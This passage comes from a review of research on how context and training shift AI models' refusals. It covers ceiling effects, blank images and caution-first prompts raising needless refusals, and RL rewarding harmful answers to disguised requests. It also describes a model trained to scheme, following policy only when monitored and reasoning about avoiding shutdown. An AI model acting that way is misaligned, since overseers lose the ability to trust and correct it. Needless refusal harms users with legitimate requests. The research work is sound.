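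In the same study, the baseline depended heavily on the test. With no added text, Qwen3-8B complied with 63% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark but only 5.4% of those in StrongREJECT, so even a perfect guideline could have lowered compliance on StrongREJECT by no more than 5.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to behave as the guideline directs, then tested it without the text. Harmful compliance fell from 63% to 41% on HarmBench and from 5.4% to 0.3% on StrongREJECT. The training therefore removed about 94% of the harmful responses on StrongREJECT but only 35% on HarmBench. Wang and colleagues describe the StrongREJECT rate as low to begin with and little changed, which is true in percentage points.

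A small comparison of 16 conditions gives similar evidence for system prompts. It tested two models of about 8 billion parameters, each with no system prompt and with seven combinations of a minimal safety instruction, a list of principles and a list of rules. The test prompts came from OR-Bench, and general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro were used to check for lost ability. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, which has had little safety training, refused far more toxic prompts with any of these system prompts than with none. Its best results came within 5% of those of RealSafe-R1-8B, a related model with extra safety training. RealSafe refused 98 to 100% of the hardest harmless prompts, so a system prompt calling for more caution could barely raise that rate. The two models have different architectures, and each condition had only three runs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

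### What happens when researchers leave out models at the ceiling

Some researchers deal with ceiling effects by excluding models that have already reached the ceiling. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) tested whether a long conversation changes how safely a model responds. Two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages with no set task, and several pairs drifted into spiritual language. The researchers then added the finished conversation before 300 hazardous science requests from the SOSBench-Lite benchmark.

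The share of safe responses rose in all five models that had room to improve. The rise was large for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, modest for Grok 4.3 and marginal for GPT-4.1 nano. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were at the ceiling with and without the conversation. Lopez-Sola and colleagues include both Claude models in the main comparison but leave them out of the breakdown by scientific field and the comparison between conversations that ended in spiritual language and those that didn't.

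Exclusions like these make the average effect larger. If five models each gain 20 points and two models at the ceiling gain nothing, the average is 20 points without the ceiling models and 14.3 with them. Both averages are correct, but the first describes only the models with room to improve, while the second describes all seven. A sample with a larger share of models at the ceiling would have a smaller overall average, even if the conversation had the same effect on each model. Readers need each model's baseline and change to interpret either average.

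Excluding a model can also distort a comparison between conditions. Sonnet's conversations reached the spiritual state, but its safety score could not rise afterwards, so leaving Sonnet out makes that state look more beneficial than an average over all the models would. The spiritual and non-spiritual conversations also came largely from different models, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues are rightly cautious for that reason. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic lowered harmful compliance too.

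The researchers' analysis of system prompts involves a riskier exclusion. They left three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) out of the averages because these gave safe responses more than 90% of the time with no system prompt. The other five started between 36 and 72%. Excluding models based on the baseline alone can hide harm, because a model near the ceiling still has plenty of room to get worse. In the conversation experiment, the researchers reported that the Claude models were at ceiling in both arms, which rules out a large loss.

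A system prompt telling the model that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes sharply raised the share of safe responses among the less cautious models, although it had looked as if it might make models less safe. It also made them refuse many more harmless questions. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care raised safe responses sharply too, with little increase in over-refusal. Neither result shows whether the prompts would make a model less safe if it already responded safely more than 90% of the time.

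Models selected for low baselines also tend to score higher on a second measurement, whatever the researcher adds, because some low scores are partly due to chance. This is a minor concern here. With 300 requests, a true rate of 72% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance is unlikely to have put a model on the wrong side of the gap between 72% and 90%.

### Why an adherence test needs an arm without the rule

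Suppose an operator tells an agent to ask a file's owner before deleting it, and the agent asks in 97% of tasks. If the agent also asks in 95% of tasks without the rule, the rule accounts for only 2 percentage points. A second agent might ask in 97% of tasks with the rule and 10% without it, so the rule accounts for 87 points. A test that measures adherence only with the rule in place would give both agents the same score.

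The score of 97% may be enough for an operator who only wants agents to ask owners. But it is poor evidence that an agent reads and applies its instructions, which will matter if the operator later writes an unusual rule. The second agent has shown that it can change its behaviour to fit a rule, while the first has mostly shown that it already behaved that way.

The rule still prevents two in five of the first agent's failures, so the agent is not ignoring it. But a difference this small takes a large experiment to confirm. With 1,000 separate tasks in each arm, the 95% interval for the 2-point gain would run from about 0.3 to 3.7 points.

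The no-rule arm should differ from the other arm only in the rule. If one arm has a long system prompt and the other has none, the prompt's length or the role it assigns could cause the difference in results. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested prompts that don't mention safety and found that "You are an AI agent." and "You are a philosopher." left the share of safe responses mostly unchanged, while "You are a tax accountant." raised it moderately. A better control keeps the agent's role and other duties and replaces the rule with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

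Experimenters can also choose rules that the model would rarely follow by default. The operator in the example could require the agent to log the reason for each deletion. If the agent does this in 5% of tasks without the rule and 90% with it, it is clearly responding to its instructions, at least harmless ones. To test a safety rule more directly, the experimenter could tell the agent that the owner has already approved the deletion of certain files. An agent that uses this information should stop asking about those files and keep asking about the rest. Because the agent already asks before deleting files, the original rule could barely raise the rate of asking, but the approval could lower it almost to zero for the approved files.

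## Experiments on harmless requests, where context can still change refusals

If a model refuses 12% of a set of harmless requests, added context can raise that rate by up to 88 percentage points. Experiments on such requests have found some very large changes, even from context that contained no information about the request.

### A blank image added to unchanged text

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent each request to a model twice, once as text alone and once with a blank white image attached. (A different team used the harm gap to compare Llama and Qwen.) The image file was the same for every request, so it couldn't help a model judge any particular one.

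The researchers used 100 harmless prompts at each of three levels of sensitivity. The neutral prompts were everyday instructions. The borderline prompts came from OR-Bench and looked toxic. The topic-matched prompts covered the same subjects as a set of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused, first without the image and then with it.

| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Topic-matched |
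|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 3 → 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 4 → 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 11 → 18 |

On the neutral prompts, three of the four models changed by at most 2 points, probably because hardly any of these requests were close to being refused. Many of the borderline prompts were close enough for the same push towards caution to affect refusals.

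The first 100 borderline prompts covered only deception and harassment because the OR-Bench file lists prompts by category. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the three models that had responded to the image, using 30 prompts from each of ten categories. Refusals rose by 52.3 percentage points for Claude, 36.3 for GPT-4o mini and 34.7 for Flash-Lite. Claude's outcome changed on 159 of the 300 prompts, in 158 cases from an answer to a refusal.

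A language model graded the replies, and it could have counted a change of style as a refusal. In a related experiment with human labels, the grader overcounted refusals by 4.1 points for text alone and 7.8 points with an image. The difference of 3.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.3 to 15.9. Grading error therefore can't explain the results for Claude or GPT-4o mini, but it could explain a good part of Flash-Lite's original 23-point rise.

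A model might reasonably be more careful when a request comes with an image, if people attach images more often to risky requests. Zhang and colleagues had no data on whether people do this, but they argue that such a rule shouldn't depend on which meaningless image is attached. Two models' refusal rates did depend on the image. Flash-Lite's was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Claude's was 28 points higher with an image of a typed caption about a mountain landscape than with a blank image of the same size. GPT-4o mini responded about equally to every image, which fits a simple rule about attachments.

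Telling the models to ignore the image reduced refusals only a little. When a system prompt described the image as a placeholder with no information, refusals fell from 64% to 52% for Claude, from 43% to 36% for GPT-4o mini and from 34% to 28% for Flash-Lite.

In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same instruction raised refusals from 14% to 47%. In a follow-up test without an image, the model refused 14% of the borderline prompts with no system prompt, 24% with one that told it to respond to the text of the request, and 40% when the system prompt also told it to disregard any attached file. A researcher who had tried only the blank image would have concluded that context hardly affects this model.

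### The same image with harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues also attached the blank image to harmful prompts from OR-Bench. Harmful compliance fell from 18% to 0% for Claude, from 11% to 5% for Flash-Lite, from 6% to 1% for GPT-4o mini and from 14% to 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They conclude that the needless refusals caused by the image don't decrease as its benefit does. This is correct in percentage points, which are what matter to users.

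But the image's effects on harmless and harmful prompts differ in size partly because they are measured in percentage points. For GPT-4o mini, the image multiplied the odds of refusing a borderline harmless prompt by 6.2 and divided the odds of a harmful reply by 6.3. These figures are so close partly by luck, because one more harmful reply with the image would have halved the second. Still, an influence of about the same strength could produce a 34-point change on the harmless prompts and a 5-point change on the harmful ones. Although the image prevented five of the model's six harmful replies and caused none, the exact McNemar test still gives a *p*-value of 0.063.

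With the image, Claude's harmful compliance fell to zero, but its needless refusals rose so much that its harm gap fell from 0.70 to 0.37, if every reply that isn't harmful counts as a refusal. A test with only harmful prompts would have made the image look like a great success.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful reply is than a needless refusal. Zhang and colleagues calculate the break-even ratio. If a share π of requests is harmful, the ratio is

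((1 − π)/π) × (rise in needless refusals / fall in harmful compliance).

If 1% of requests are harmful, Claude's ratio is 99 × 51/18, or about 280, so a harmful reply would have to be at least that many times as bad as a needless refusal for the image to be worth using. This calculation treats every harmless request as borderline, which exaggerates how many needless refusals the image would cause in ordinary use. If only one in ten harmless requests were borderline and the rest were neutral, the ratio would be about 28, because the image didn't change how often Claude refused neutral requests.

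### Measuring again away from the floor

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, was much closer to the floor. Zhang and colleagues tried five open models and chose this one for further tests because it responded most strongly to the image. In one of those tests, its refusals of borderline prompts rose from 53% to 82%, while its harmful compliance fell from 2% to 1%.

The paper rightly calls the result on harmful prompts an underpowered null. Two harmful replies are too few for McNemar's test to detect a benefit, even if both were eliminated.

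The researchers then repeated the test on 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, where the same model had more room to improve. With plain wording, the image reduced harmful compliance from 17% to 7%. It prevented ten harmful replies and caused none (*p* = 0.002). In those ten cases, the model without the image had refused in its first sentence and then supplied the harmful content, while the model with the image kept to its refusal.

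The image therefore prevented 59% of the harmful replies on HarmBench. OR-Bench had two harmful replies, and 59% of two is about one, which is the net change that the earlier test found. The two results agree well, although only the HarmBench result is statistically significant, and highly so.

The image did not always have a larger benefit when there was more harmful compliance to reduce. When the researchers disguised the same HarmBench requests in three ways, baseline harmful compliance rose to between 51% and 63%. The image lowered it by 12 percentage points in one version and 5 in another, and raised it by 10 in the third. Only the 12-point fall was statistically significant.

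In two other open models, the image increased harmful compliance on plain requests, from 48% to 81% for Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 76% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Measuring compliance on a different scale cannot reconcile these rises with the falls in Claude and Flash-Lite.

Zhang and colleagues list Pixtral among the models in which the image didn't increase needless refusals. Its refusal rate on borderline prompts fell from 4% to 2% with the image. If the image makes Pixtral less cautious, this rate should drop, but it could drop by at most 4 points, so the small change may be a floor effect too.

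### Instructions to put caution first

A direct instruction to be cautious can have an even larger effect than a blank image. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) gave tool-using agents 51 legitimate tasks, each with and without an unfounded warning. The agents had either their original prompt or an added instruction to put caution first. Xiao counted a needless abstention when an agent completed a task without the warning but failed to complete it with the warning.

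| Model | Needless abstention, original prompt | Needless abstention, caution first | Completion of tasks without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% → 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% → 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% → 71% |

Gemini had the lowest baseline and the largest increase. It also had the most room to increase, but only by a modest margin (90 points, compared with 72 for GPT-5.4). The instruction produced 85% of the possible increase for Gemini, 55% for DeepSeek and 19% for GPT-5.4. The models rank in the same order on the odds scale, so headroom doesn't explain why Gemini responded so strongly. A low baseline didn't mean that a model would respond weakly to pressure to be more cautious.

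The figures for GPT-5.4 understate the effect of the instruction. Because Xiao counted only tasks that the agent completed without a warning, needless abstention couldn't exceed 71% once completion of those tasks had dropped to 71%. On the tasks with an unfounded warning, GPT-5.4 completed 17 fewer with the caution-first instruction, a fall of 33 points. Completion fell by 51 points for DeepSeek and 80 for Gemini, again in the same order.

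If Xiao had used only tasks without a warning, the instruction would have appeared to have no effect on Gemini, because those tasks contained nothing for a cautious agent to react to.

Each agent attempted each task only once under each prompt, and GPT-5.4 graded the results, including its own. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the change in Gemini. The 95% interval for its rate of needless abstention is 4% to 21% with the original prompt and 74% to 93% with the caution-first instruction.

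### Explanations that should reassure a model

Context that explains why a request is legitimate can make refusals more likely rather than less. A 2025 forum post, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, describes a small experiment in which four models had to rewrite harmful queries as safe ones of similar length and technical level. The author ran 100 items three times on each model and compared refusals with and without the phrase "for AI safety research".

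The phrase increased refusals in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning mode on, did the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse, but its output was partial or poor, which a count of refusals alone would have missed.

This was a quick, informal test of models that are now old, so it is weak evidence about how common the effect is. But it shows why experimenters shouldn't assume in advance whether a phrase will raise or lower refusals. Someone who expected the phrase to reassure the models might have measured only how far refusals could fall. The input also included the harmful queries, so the task is harmless only if judged by the requested output.

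Longer explanations have produced mixed results. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built MS-XSB, a benchmark of 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. Every prompt is harmless within its scenario, though often not outside it. In one scenario, a user learning German wants a translation of a question about buying weapons on the dark web.

The researchers included the scenario with the first prompt. After that, the model received only the current prompt and up to four of its previous responses. People graded the responses of four open models released in 2024 and early 2025.

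DeepSeek-R1, the most willing of the four to help, complied fully with 70% of the prompts in the first five turns and 56% over all 20, which implies about 51% in the last 15. Qwen2-VL, the least willing, fell from just under 40% to 27%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deviations accumulated because each unexpected response became part of the context for later ones. Another possible cause is that the models no longer had the scenario description and had to infer it from their own responses.

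When Yuan and colleagues ran the prompts without any context, DeepSeek-Coder refused far more often, by more than 40 points in some cases. For the other three models, full refusals stayed about the same or fell slightly, by less than 20 points. Their refusal rates were not close to the floor or the ceiling, so this is fairly good evidence that an explanation can leave the refusal rate largely unchanged.

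Full compliance also generally fell without the context, so partial refusals must have become more common. The context seems to have helped these models give complete answers even where it didn't reduce outright refusals.

### Caution about causal claims

Default caution also includes hedging, such as pointing out that the evidence for a claim is weak. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested this in four recent models, using six scenarios that each described a correlation that didn't establish a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted them because they already wanted fewer meetings.

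In the academic version, the prompt asked the model to examine causal relationships in the data. In the practical version, it asked for advice that the user could present at a management meeting. Okumura ran each version of each scenario ten times per model, with no system prompt. A response counted as cautious only if it named a specific problem with the causal claim, such as another possible cause.

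Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their practical advice from the perspective of causal relationships. These were new runs, so the rates before that request differ slightly from those in the first comparison. The table shows the percentage of cautious responses.

| Model | Academic question | Practical advice | Before being asked to reconsider | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 93.3 |
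| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

Between 71.4% and 100% of the responses that at first lacked caution became cautious after the follow-up. The models could therefore recognise the problems but mostly didn't mention them when giving advice. Default caution of this kind was close to a floor in practical advice, and one sentence raised it by 67 to 87 points.

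Okumura suggests that the pressure to be helpful suppresses caution. The experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that models rarely volunteer causal caveats but give them when asked. Both the academic prompt and the follow-up explicitly mentioned causal relationships. An academic prompt without that phrase, or a follow-up that only asked the model to think again, would help separate the two explanations. Most responses were also limited to 1,000 tokens, which might have cut off caveats near the end of long advice.

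Caution varied widely among the scenarios in the practical averages. One prompt asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI, and 34 of the 40 responses to it were cautious. The other five asked for help with a proposal or a plan, and only one of the 200 responses to them was cautious. Okumura noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a new test with more questions of each type.

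Nearly all these scores were at one limit or the other, so the experiment couldn't compare the models well. Okumura found no significant difference between them in practical advice (*p* = 0.249) and rightly doesn't take this as proof that they are equally cautious. Three models also scored 100% on the academic questions, so those questions couldn't show any difference between them.

All six scenarios were about AI in business, and all the prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every response, including its own. Okumura blindly graded 50 of that model's practical responses and gave 90% of them the same score. That level of disagreement is far too small to explain the difference between the two versions, but the results may not apply to other fields, such as medicine, or to other languages.

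### How well the claim that context changes little holds up

Context can substantially change how often preference-trained models refuse requests. It has less effect on blatantly harmful requests, where many models have little room to become more cautious, and on plainly harmless ones.

An average over everyday traffic can make the claim look true. If 5% of requests to Claude were borderline and the rest neutral, adding the blank image would raise its overall refusal rate by about 2.6 points, even though the rate for borderline requests would rise by 51 points. An operator who cares about people with sensitive but legitimate questions needs to measure borderline requests separately.

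The experiments also tend to exaggerate how much context matters in typical use. Zhang and colleagues drew their borderline prompts from a benchmark of requests that models are likely to refuse by mistake, and Xiao's largest effects came from tasks that contained a warning. These choices are reasonable for detecting an effect but don't show how often it occurs.

Some models showed no significant change even though they had room to refuse more or less often, so neither a ceiling nor a floor can explain their results. Qwen2.5-VL refused 37% of borderline prompts both with and without the blank image. InternVL3 went from 48% without the image to 55% with it, which wasn't statistically significant. This is good evidence that the image had little effect on these models, but other context might still affect them. Gemini 2.5 Flash also hardly responded to the image, but it responded strongly to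 a few words in a system prompt.

A ceiling can account for only part of the variation between models. With the image, refusals of the borderline prompts rose from 72% to 80% in Qwen2-VL and from 54% to 82% in its successor, Qwen3-VL. Qwen2-VL had less room to rise, but Qwen3-VL still responded more strongly after allowing for the different baselines, as its odds of refusal grew by a factor of 3.9, compared with 1.6 for Qwen2-VL.

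A large change in refusals doesn't mean that a model has used the context well. Irrelevant context changed these models' refusals too much. The blank image gave them no reason to refuse, and telling them it was meaningless undid only a fraction of its effect.

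## Experiments that change the training and then test the default

To find out where a model's default caution came from, researchers can compare the model before and after a stage of training, or carry out the training themselves and test the result. Adding text to a finished model's prompt can't show this. Training can also create headroom, which makes the effect of a warning or a rule easier to see.

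### Refusals before chat training

A 2024 study compared three small base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) with their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat versions 90%. The base models' refusal rate was a surprise because many people had assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning.

The 48% is a rough measure of caution. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals worded differently and includes replies in which the model claims not to know how to do something, as LLaMA 1 often did. Such apologies are common on the web, so a base model may be continuing the text in a familiar way.

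Critics also questioned whether these base models had been trained without chat data. The developers of Qwen2 used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pre-training text and mixed in instructions with answers, and they may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its training data. But LLaMA 1 was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests, so leaked ChatGPT replies can't fully explain why base models refuse.

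In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public dataset, had a much lower refusal rate of 13%. The rate rose to 100% with a system prompt that described a curious user and an assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. The prompt didn't mention safety, and many of the refusals were again claims of incompetence. Added context can therefore greatly raise a model's refusal rate when it isn't already near the ceiling, without necessarily making the model more cautious.

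Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, was trained on example conversations without any preference training, so the 42-point difference between base and chat models does not measure the effect of preference training either.

### How few examples it takes

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024) that a few hundred example refusals are enough to make a model much safer. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on general instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired an unsafe request with a refusal written by GPT-3.5. When safety examples made up 3% of the data, the model became substantially less harmful, and its scores on standard ability tests hardly changed.

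Bianchi and colleagues found that over-refusal grew with the number of safety examples in the training data. The model trained on 2,000 of them responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about killing weeds. It still answered ordinary instructions, so a test with only harmful and ordinary requests would not have revealed the problem. They suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that look unsafe.

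This experiment shows that training on example replies can produce refusals without preference training, but not how much each method contributes to the caution in today's chat models, because developers usually combine the two.

### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Later training can also reduce caution. In chat experiments, fine-tuning on a few harmful examples has removed refusals, and even harmless data has weakened them. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested whether the same happens to agents.

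The test used 144 simulated tasks from the ToolEmu benchmark, with separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Most tasks are legitimate but need care. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record.

All four models chosen for the experiment scored poorly on safety from the start, although Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become less so with helpfulness training. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Their developers had given them safety training, but refusing harmful chat requests evidently doesn't guarantee caution with a legitimate task.

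Plaut therefore used DPO to train the models for safety first and then for helpfulness. The preference pairs came from 27 models' attempts at the tasks. Plaut trained on half the tasks and tested on the rest, and the model that graded the final results was never the one whose ratings had guided the training. After safety training, Qwen asked the user for the new dose instead of guessing it.

The table gives averages over the four models and both graders, calculated from Plaut's results for the setting that let training change the models more.

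| Additional training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |

Plaut measures persistence by comparing the safety-trained models with models trained only for helpfulness. The safety-trained models were 0.91 points above that baseline before the second stage and 0.76 points above it afterwards, so about 84% of the gain persisted.

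However, the helpfulness training may have been too weak to test persistence properly. On its own, it left average helpfulness at about 2.2 on a scale that went up to 3. After safety training, it raised helpfulness by only 0.14 points out of a possible 1.5 or so. Plaut doubts that the training was simply ineffective but hasn't ruled it out.

The result also depends on the grader. Models trained on GPT-5 mini's ratings and graded by Qwen 3 32B kept all of their safety gain on average, while models trained on Qwen's ratings and graded by GPT-5 mini kept about 72%. The experiment is decent evidence that mild helpfulness training leaves most of this caution in place, but stronger training might not.

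### Training that rewards harmful answers

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used reinforcement learning to directly reward gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for harmful answers.

The researchers first gave some copies of the model "character training" on a written constitution. Its five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six listed cheeses. The model already partly followed the first three, and this ceiling made any improvement harder to see. The last two helped avoid the problem because, before character training, the model rarely chose the American company or the listed cheese when offered a choice. Afterwards it almost always did.

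The researchers then trained the models to answer harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The reward penalised harmful answers when the same requests were worded plainly. They tested the models on 313 new requests from StrongREJECT and counted the answers that a judge rated seriously harmful.

The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of the maths versions before this training and 82% after 60 steps. Its rate of harmful answers to plain requests started at zero and barely changed. The character-trained models started at 1.4% or less on the maths versions and averaged 60% after 60 steps. After 120 steps they reached 85 to 91%, close to the 92% of the model without character training.

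Character training therefore slowed the change but didn't prevent it. The rule against harm may not have caused the delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule reached 59%, about the same as the others.

A further experiment shows that a floor on plain requests can hide a large change in behaviour. The researchers replaced the maths wording with an opening paragraph in which the user claimed to be one of the people who grade the model. Before training, gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers with or without the paragraph. Because the rate had ample room to rise, this was good evidence that the paragraph had little effect at that stage. After 150 training steps that rewarded harmful answers only when the paragraph was present, the model answered 96% of the requests harmfully with it and under 1% without it. A test of plain requests would have given nearly the same score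 before and after training.

### Reminding the models of their constitution

After 60 steps of the maths training, Khursheed and colleagues gave two of the character-trained models the constitution again. They had trained each model from two starting points with three random seeds, for a total of 12 training runs. They put the constitution in the developer message (where an operator's instructions go), with an instruction to consider it while reasoning. Harmful compliance fell in all 12 runs, but most of the effect of the maths training remained.

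The developer message had no control of similar length, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of a long instruction to think carefully. In a second test with a better control, the researchers started the model's reasoning either with a sentence about checking the request against its constitution or with one about restating the problem. The constitution sentence produced a lower rate of harmful answers in 11 of the 12 trainings.

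Across all 12, the two openings led to different outcomes in 677 of 3,458 pairs. The model refused with the constitution sentence and answered with the control in 524 of these, and did the reverse in the other 153. The constitution sentence therefore produced a net reduction of about 11 percentage points in the share of requests answered. The pairs aren't independent, because they come from two models and the same set of requests, but chance is unlikely to explain such a lopsided split.

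The same reminder would have been almost impossible to evaluate before the maths training. At a harmful compliance rate of 1.4%, a model gives about four harmful answers to 313 requests. Even if the reminder prevented all of them, the exact McNemar test would not detect the effect.

Headroom doesn't guarantee a large effect, though. Safety guidelines sharply reduced unsafe responses in the Qwen3 models described earlier, but the constitution left most of the harmful answers in place here. One possible reason is that the training had taught these models to argue their way around the rules, so reminding them of the rules may do little. After 120 steps, the character-trained models argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without character training did so before 34% of its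 harmful answers.

These results are weak evidence about how much a reminder would help an ordinary deployed model. Developers don't normally reward a model for harmful answers, and here half of each training batch had the maths wording. The researchers tested one 20-billion-parameter model and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The models had also already learned the constitution, so the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to an unfamiliar rule from an operator. It does show that a reminder can have a measurable effect on models that would have shown almost none at the floor.

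### When the StrongREJECT score returns to its starting point

In another experiment, StrongREJECT scores ended close to where they began while another behaviour changed greatly. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, in which a model behaves as its developers want when it is observed and pursues its own goals when it is not. They first trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to maximise the help it gives to all users over time, to treat rules as means to an end and to know how monitoring works. None of the training examples showed scheming.

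They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for good work and for following a company policy that made it less helpful. In the sales task, for example, the policy was to push the expensive plan even when the free one suited the user. The model could read a file that showed whether the session was monitored. Every training session was monitored, so a model that always followed the policy would earn the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored.

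The researchers measured how much more often the model followed the policy when monitored. The table gives the results before reinforcement learning and the average difference afterwards.

| Task | Followed policy when monitored, before | Followed policy when unmonitored, before | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the expensive plan | 9.9% | 0% | 10 points | 95 points |
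| Withhold help on sensitive topics | 19.4% | 1.4% | 18 points | 43 points |
| Skip code checks for free users | 1.0% | 0% | 1 point | 61 points |

The small differences before reinforcement learning are partly a floor effect. If a model follows the policy in only 1% of monitored sessions, the difference can't exceed 1 percentage point, however much its behaviour depends on monitoring. In the sales and code-checking tasks, the difference was already as large as the monitored rate allowed. When the model followed the policy, most of its reasoning already involved avoiding shutdown so that it could keep helping users. Reinforcement learning may therefore have revealed an existing dependence on monitoring as well as strengthening it. Either way, the model behaved very differently when unobserved after this training, which is what matters to someone relying on it.

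Harmful compliance on StrongREJECT rose from 0.3% in the original model to 5.5% after the first stage of training, and reinforcement learning then reversed the increase. A developer who compared only the first and last versions would have seen little change. The temporary increase was only 5.2 percentage points, but it made harmful answers about 18 times as common.

The first stage also lowered the model's scores for honesty and awareness of its own situation, and raised its score for pursuing goals such as self-preservation. Training on the sales task lowered honesty further. Over-refusal, truthfulness on common misconceptions and flattery of the user stayed about the same. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues think these changes would be unlikely to make a developer discard the model.

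StrongREJECT missed the dependence on monitoring mainly because the researchers didn't vary whether the model appeared to be monitored, not because the score was low. A harder set of harmful requests would have missed it for the same reason. The dependence may be fairly specific to these tasks, which all had a similar conflict between a policy and a user. It didn't appear in an independent test in which the agent had to report a recommendation that it be replaced, and the result replicated fully on only one of the other models.

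### A learned phrase or a judgement about harm

A model that has mainly learned to open its reply with an apology when a request contains alarming words will also refuse many harmless requests. A model that has learned to judge harm should refuse fewer of these and still recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. The experiments suggest that current training teaches both behaviours to some extent.

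Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples phrased as questions didn't make the model reliably safer when it was given instructions. A model trained on "How do I break into a house?" could still respond unsafely when asked to write a guide to breaking into a house. The two requests are equally harmful, so the training must have tied refusal partly to how a request is phrased.

Other evidence links refusals to the harmfulness of the request, even in base models. The 2024 comparison calculated the average difference in internal activity between harmful and harmless requests. Removing that pattern from Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 almost eliminated their refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removing it didn't have this effect on LLaMA 1, whose refusals may work differently.

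Recognising harm is also not enough to make a model refuse. After the maths training, about 86% of the character-trained models' seriously harmful answers followed reasoning in which the model described the request as harmful or questioned whether to answer it. The figure was 24% for gpt-oss-20b without character training. The maths training had changed what the character-trained models did after considering the harm more than whether they considered it.

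A more direct way to separate the refusal sentence from the judgement behind it is to train a model on the reasons for refusing and leave the sentence out. The test would need harmful requests in new wording and harmless requests that resemble them. If the model refused fewer harmless requests and still declined the harmful ones, the refusal sentence in ordinary safety examples would be a likely cause of some needless refusals.

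## Surveys of how cautious current models are by default

Current models differ widely in how cautious they are by default. On one set of 141 biology requests, Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the time and Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6%. A warning could therefore raise Llama's refusal rate by almost 100 percentage points, but Kimi's by at most about 5. Defaults can also change between releases, and some refusals may come from a filter outside the model.

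### Nineteen models on graded biology requests

Weidener and colleagues ran the RefusalBench survey in May 2026. They wrote the requests in sets of three, with the same protein-design task but a different target in each request. In one set, the first request is for a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, an ordinary human protein. The second replaces EGFR with a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third with a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. The researchers call the three levels benign, borderline and dual-use. Even the dual-use requests have a legitimate research purpose.

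The 15 control prompts had no such purpose. They asked for practical steps towards something harmful, and every model should refuse them. Each model answered every prompt five times. The table gives the percentage of replies from nine of the 19 models that were direct or indirect refusals. Youden's *J* compares the dual-use requests with the benign ones.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All three levels | Control prompts | *J* |
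|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 100 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 90.9 | 100 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 75.0 | 100 | 0.667 |
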